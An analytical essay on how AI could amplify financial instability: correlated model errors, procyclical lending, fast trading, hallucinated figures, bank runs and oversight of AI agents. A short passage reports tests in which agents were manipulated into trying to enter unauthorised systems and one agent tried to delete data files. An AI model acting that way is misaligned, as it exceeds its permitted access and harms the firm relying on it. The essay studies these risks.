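Zhang (2026) collected daily Buy and Sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026 in *Unanimously Bullish*. All three models made a call on the same stock on the same day 189 times. Of these joint calls, 97.0 percent were unanimous Buys in calm markets and 95.6 percent were after a market fall. Zhang puts the correlation of the models' errors at 0.96, which makes them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters by the formula above. Their majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, about as often as a single model. A majority of three independent voters, each as accurate as a single model, would have been right 64.9 percent of the time.

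These numbers overstate how similar the models are. Zhang doesn't count Hold ratings as calls, so the comparison may leave out a stock that two models favour and one has doubts about. DeepSeek made 746 calls, 205 of them Sells, and for about three-quarters of the 746, at least one other model made no Buy or Sell call. The error correlation adds little to the agreement rate, because there are only two possible calls and two models that are both wrong must have made the same one.

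The sample is also narrow, covering 24 large American stocks, mostly in technology, and a single sell-off. Zhang chose the stocks and also rated them by hand, and 830 of those 833 calls were Buys, a higher share than for any of the models. The bullishness may be due as much to the choice of stocks as to AI. The models' shared judgment was not especially bad, either. In calm markets, their unanimous Buys were right 61.9 percent of the time, while 53.2 percent of all the stocks' 20-day returns were positive.

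Actual orders would be more useful evidence than recommendations. Zhang cites a study of them, Wang's *Large language models, price discovery, and synchronized trading* (2026). By Zhang's account, order flow in firms with hard-to-read disclosures became more one-sided after the public launch of ChatGPT. This is consistent with traders making the same errors because they relied on the same models, but it could also mean that LLMs helped more traders understand the disclosures. Prices would tend to reverse later if the trades were mistakes, and to hold if they reflected real news.

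### Why the results differ

The premise that similar models produce similar actions looks strongest when firms use them to answer the same factual question from the same data, such as whether a borrower will repay. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. The premise is weaker when the best action depends on what others will do. In those cases, identical copies of an LLM can choose different actions, though Q-learning algorithms can all make the same bad choice.

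The finding that LLMs herd less than people doesn't contradict this. Hansen and Lee gave informed traders separate private signals, so agents that followed their own signals made varied trades. Banks that buy the same data have less private information, and if their models follow the shared data faithfully, they could all make the same trade without imitating each other. Hansen and Lee explicitly leave this problem, which they call model monoculture, to other research.

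Incentives explain more of the difference. In Hansen and Lee's market, a trader profits from knowing what the asset is worth. Saxena and colleagues' agents earn more by predicting a price that depends on everyone's forecasts, so they benefit from going along with the others. Real traders face both incentives, and the second probably becomes relatively stronger in a boom, when Shabsigh and Boukherouaa expect herding to be worst.

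Real firms also write their own prompts, hold different portfolios and set their own risk limits, so two banks with the same model may still trade differently. These experiments mostly remove such differences. But firms all want to make money, and the profit guidance in Hansen and Lee's experiment pushed the models towards following the crowd.

These experiments tested LLMs and simple trading algorithms, not lending, while the 2021 claim about credit decisions mainly concerns models that predict default from borrowers' records. Lenders also relied on the same credit bureaus and scoring formulas long before they adopted machine learning, so their errors were never independent. If ρ was already 0.5, twenty lenders were equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones before any of them adopted AI, and raising ρ to 0.9 would lower that to 1.1. AI would then still reduce independent judgment, but by much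 less than a comparison with twenty independent lenders suggests.

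## Procyclicality and the amplification of shocks

Lending decisions affect the default data that credit models use to inform later decisions. When defaults fall, a model estimates less risk and the lender approves more loans. Easier credit can lower defaults further, because borrowers in trouble can refinance and because extra spending supports other people's incomes. In a downturn, defaults rise, the lender rejects more applicants, and people who were counting on a new loan to repay an old one default too.

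Boukherouaa and colleagues spell out only the upward half of this loop. They accept that lending was procyclical before AI, but claim that AI/ML may automate, accelerate and obscure the loop.

Automating loan decisions could either amplify or dampen the credit cycle. It removes loan officers who hold back in a boom because they remember the last crash, but also those who panic in a slump. An automated lender can still lend more freely in good years without anyone deciding to, because applicants have higher incomes and fewer missed payments, so an unchanged model approves more of them. If the bank also retrains the model on data from those years, the same applicant may get a better score than before.

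Retraining an AI model could also obscure the loop. If a bank cuts the minimum deposit on a mortgage from 20 to 10 percent, a supervisor can see the change in its lending policy. If retraining has the same effect, no written rule has changed, and the bank can truthfully report the same risk threshold as last year. A supervisor could ask the bank to run the same thousand old applications through each new version of the model. A rise in approvals would reveal looser standards, though the check would miss any loosening due to improvements in applicants' data.

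### Strength and speed

Acceleration is easy to confuse with a stronger response. In an invented example, a shock pushes the default rate one percentage point above normal. If lenders did nothing, 0.6 of any deviation would carry over to the next year. Their tightening adds a further fraction, r, so the deviation d follows

d(next year) = (0.6 + r) × d(this year)

With no response, 13 percent of the original deviation would remain after four years. A response of 0.1 would leave 24 percent and a response of 0.3 would leave 66 percent, while at 0.4 the deviation would never fade.

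If lenders react within the same year instead of the next, the shock itself grows to 1/(1 − r) points, and each year's deviation is 0.6/(1 − r) times the one before.

| Lenders' response (r) | When they react | Highest deviation | Left after four years | Total over all years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Next year | 1.00 points | 0.24 points | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | Same year | 1.11 points | 0.22 points | 3.3 |
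| 0.3 | Next year | 1.00 points | 0.66 points | 10 |
| 0.3 | Same year | 1.43 points | 0.77 points | 10 |

Reacting sooner raises the peak but leaves the total unchanged, while the stronger response triples the total. The peak still matters because a bank needs enough capital to cover its losses when they arrive. But evidence that AI makes lenders react faster doesn't show that it makes the whole cycle larger. A bank that notices trouble early might even need only a smaller adjustment.

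### Evidence from lending

The most relevant evidence comes from China and mostly weighs against the 2021 claim. In *Data vs collateral* (2020), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues studied more than two million Chinese firms that had borrowed both from banks and from Ant Group, a technology company that uses machine learning and large amounts of data to make loans. Bank credit moved with local house prices, but Ant's credit did not once the researchers controlled for demand. Ant's credit responded to each firm's own characteristics, such as its transaction volume, rather than to local business conditions.

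In one of the best-known credit loops, higher property prices make collateral more valuable, which supports more borrowing and pushes prices up again. A lender that relies on data instead of collateral weakens that loop. However, the data behind this result end before the pandemic, and in a national recession most firms' transactions fall at once, so a lender that follows them closely could cut credit to nearly everyone. Ant also had both different data and different algorithms from the banks, which makes it hard to attribute the result to machine learning alone.

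In an earlier working paper from the same institution, *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?* (2019), Gambacorta and three co-authors tested credit models on 2017 loans from a Chinese fintech company. Tighter rules on shadow banking (lending outside the regular banks) caused credit to shrink that year. After this shock, the machine learning model, which used non-traditional data, predicted losses and defaults better than traditional models. This weakens the idea that newer models are the first to fail in new conditions. It doesn't show that they steady lending, because a lender that correctly foresees more defaults will reject more applicants, so even an accurate model can be very procyclical.

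The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation report, describes a regional bank whose models look for early signs of cash-flow trouble at small businesses. In 2022 the models flagged, at least three months ahead, over 95 percent of the loans that went bad, and more than 80 percent of the flagged borrowers avoided default. The bank used the warnings to reschedule repayments, which would weaken the procyclical loop, but another bank could use the same warnings to withdraw credit first. The figures are hard to interpret without a count of false alarms, since a model that flagged every borrower would catch all the bad loans, and most of the borrowers it flagged would never have defaulted anyway.

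### When a model meets something new

The tail-event claim concerns a sudden shock rather than a gradual cycle. A model trained on a period that contains nothing like the shock produces a wrong estimate of the risk. The firm acts on that estimate by selling assets or cutting credit lines, which lowers prices and leaves its borrowers short of cash. Other firms' models then process data showing worse conditions and prompt the same response. This amplification depends on connections between firms. If an isolated lender makes the same mistake, its own shareholders bear most of the losses.

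The 2021 paper's one illustration, the improvement in American credit scores during the pandemic, fits the start of this sequence but not the rest. Boukherouaa and colleagues take the example from two 2020 sources, Harker and the Bank of England. The scores understated borrowers' risk because relief measures had inflated them. A lender that trusted them would have kept lending, which would have softened the slump at first but led to larger losses later if the relief ended too soon.

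Lenders also used their own judgment instead of simply following the scores. In the Federal Reserve's July 2020 survey of senior loan officers, banks reported tightening their standards for every main type of loan. People overrode the overly favorable scores, as one would hope, but this made credit scarcer in a recession, so human judgment was the procyclical part of the system in this case.

A misleading input of this kind would also have distorted the results of a traditional scorecard. The example is better evidence that data can lose their meaning in a crisis than that machine learning is more vulnerable to this than older methods.

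### Trading at machine speed

Fast amplification is clearer in markets. On 5 August 2024 Japan's Nikkei index fell by 12 percent, and American shares dropped too. Adrian (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Financial Markets and Financial Stability*, cited reports that sophisticated hedge funds had worsened the turmoil by acting immediately when their algorithms detected falling prices and volatility jumped. Tobias Adrian heads the IMF's Monetary and Capital Markets Department, one of the two departments that issued the 2021 paper. He compared the episode with the flash crash in American shares in May 2010 and the sudden rally in US government bonds in October 2014.

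The Nikkei regained 10 percent the next day, so the episode is better evidence that prices can move fast than that such moves last. Traders can also follow a rule to sell when prices fall without using AI. But even a brief fall can hurt a fund that trades with borrowed money, because it must post more collateral, or margin, when prices move against it. If it has to sell on Monday to raise the cash, it misses Tuesday's rebound, and its sales push prices down for other funds with the same problem. Adrian therefore wants regulators to re-examine leverage and margin in case AI produces larger and faster moves than they have planned for.

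The IMF's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* found that AI-driven exchange-traded funds turned over their holdings about once a month, compared with less than once a year for typical actively managed share funds. This too is evidence of fast trading, which can calm a market if the funds buy what others are dumping. Adrian noted that earlier trading technology often dampened volatility in times of stress. LLMs may also help quantitative investors enter less liquid markets such as corporate debt. These investors would normally make those markets easier to trade in, but a market that has come to rely on them could be in trouble if they all leave.

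The IMF's *Imagining Tomorrow's Financial Stability Challenges*, a June 2024 conference speech, repeats the tail-event warning in almost the same words as the 2023 note. It adds the phrase "mechanical groupthink" for trading programs that learn from the same history and then reverse together when something unprecedented happens. The speech also describes an opposite possibility, in which banks' financial buffers adjust in real time to dampen the cycle. They would do so if banks built them up in booms, which restrains excessive lending, and drew them down in slumps. If buffers instead grew whenever measured risk rose, banks would have to cut lending during a slump.

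### Risky trades, false figures and bank runs

In 2023 Shabsigh and Boukherouaa warned of AI systems that trade for profit without proper training in risk management. Consider a hypothetical strategy that earns $1 million in a normal month and loses $150 million in a bad one, which comes about once in ten years. It loses money over the long run, but there is a 61 percent chance that five years of training data contain no bad month, making the strategy look perfect. Such strategies have misled human traders too. An automated search that compares thousands of strategies by past profit will tend to select them, unless someone instructs it to allow for losses that the data don't contain.

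Hallucinations can become systemic only through a longer chain of failures. A model must invent a figure, a report must repeat it, other firms or their models must pick it up, and enough of them must act on it before anyone corrects it. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa note that it is difficult to trace where a generated claim came from, which would slow the correction.

Boukherouaa has since worked on the first link in that chain in the StatGPT paper, which is about official statistics, not financial stability. Tebrake and colleagues tested general-purpose AI applications and found that they frequently gave "dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". In their own system, the LLM writes a query to a statistical agency's database, which returns the published number, so the model never generates the figure. A user could still get a correct figure from the wrong series, and they call for better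 descriptions of the data to prevent ambiguous queries.

The tests support the claim that plausible errors are common, but a false inflation figure is among the easiest errors for a bank to catch, because the correct figure is public. No agency publishes the correct probability that a particular company will fail, so StatGPT's method can't help catch a mistaken estimate, which could circulate for much longer.

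Rumours are dangerous to banks for a different reason. A bank can't repay all its depositors at once because it has lent out most of their money, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw has reason to hurry even if the rumour is false. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had real losses, most of its deposits were above the insured limit, and the news spread without the need for AI. Phones and online banking already make runs fast. Generative AI makes convincing false stories easier to produce, and these could start a run on a bank that has no losses. Deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank protect such a bank better than any control on its own AI.

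In 2023, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa thought that planting false information for GenAI to pick up might not yet be a material risk, because models then relied on internet text from before 2021. Models can now search the web, so a fabricated story could reach an investment assistant the day it appears.

### When AI acts on its own output

The 2023 note's distinction between texts and decisions no longer holds up well. An AI agent's output is often still text, but that text can be a payment instruction that other software carries out without anyone having to read and believe it first. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa foresaw such systems, but their main argument was about reports.

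TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a 2026 Cambridge survey in which 52 percent of industry respondents were adopting AI agents, more than half of them only as pilots. Adoption is further behind in trading. In 2024 Adrian thought fully autonomous financial agents were still far off, and in June 2026 the FSB found little evidence of generative AI trading entirely by itself. Firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders.

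One bank in the FSB report uses an agent to look for new kinds of fraud and propose rules to block them. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and staff approve every rule before it takes effect. Each approval covers a great many payments, and staff can review every rule because the agent produces few of them. If an agent instead made 10,000 separate decisions a day, and a person spent one minute reviewing each, the bank would need about 21 full-time reviewers.

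The FSB accepts that people can't watch agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error in any of them. The final version of the report, from October, includes an insurer's tests of agents. According to Turner (2026), in *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*, testers could manipulate the agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. Such failures endanger a single firm, but they endanger the financial system if many firms' agents respond to the same manipulation, or if agents at different firms react to one another in ways their owners did not foresee.

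### Human review, stress tests and circuit breakers

The FSB lists several forms of human supervision, from approving every decision to intervening only when the system reports low confidence. It also suggests dual authorisation for large transactions and checks on whether reviewers simply approve everything. These measures could stop a mistaken payment or an absurd trade, but they would do little about the lending loop, because in a boom each loan looks reasonable to its reviewer. The problem is the total amount of lending, so someone has to monitor it and have the authority to limit it.

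Another option is to use AI to monitor AI. Some authorities are trying this, according to a May 2026 toolkit from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, mentioned in The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. AI can handle the volume of monitoring, but capable models tend to share errors, so the monitor could miss what the agent missed.

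Stress tests usually estimate how much a bank would lose in a given scenario. To test for amplification, a regulator would have to run the scenario through the models of many firms, collect their orders, work out the effect on prices, and then run the models again on the new prices. Most existing AI scenarios don't test for amplification. The FSB describes a British industry library that added AI scenarios in 2026, and gives the example of an attacker who uses agents to create fake staff accounts and commit fraud.

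Circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move, give people time to find out what is happening. They can also encourage selling if traders rush to get out before the pause. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after it halted trading on two of the first four days. A pause also helps little if the models would place the same orders when trading resumes. Kill switches shut down a firm's own system, and if many firms use them at the same moment, the market loses buyers as well as sellers. The FSB's idea of a gradual handover from machine to human operation seems better suited to a crisis.

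The FSB's twelve practices are voluntary and apply to individual firms. The consultation report recognises that common models could amplify herding and procyclicality, but a bank can follow every practice and still tighten credit at the same time as its rivals.

Stricter rules also have drawbacks. *Policymakers Must Not Stifle AI*, by Pinol, reports that Adrian warned in July 2026 against regulation that considers only downside scenarios and sacrifices productivity gains. The Chinese lending data give this warning some support, though the warning is not evidence that the risks are small. A blanket restriction on machine learning in credit could send borrowers back to banks whose lending rises and falls with house prices.

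For the slow lending loop, the countercyclical capital buffer is a more direct remedy than any of these. Regulators make banks hold extra capital in a boom and let them use it in a slump, which would lower r in the example above. They can do this without understanding anyone's model, but they have to recognise the boom in time, which would be harder if AI had hidden the fall in lending standards.
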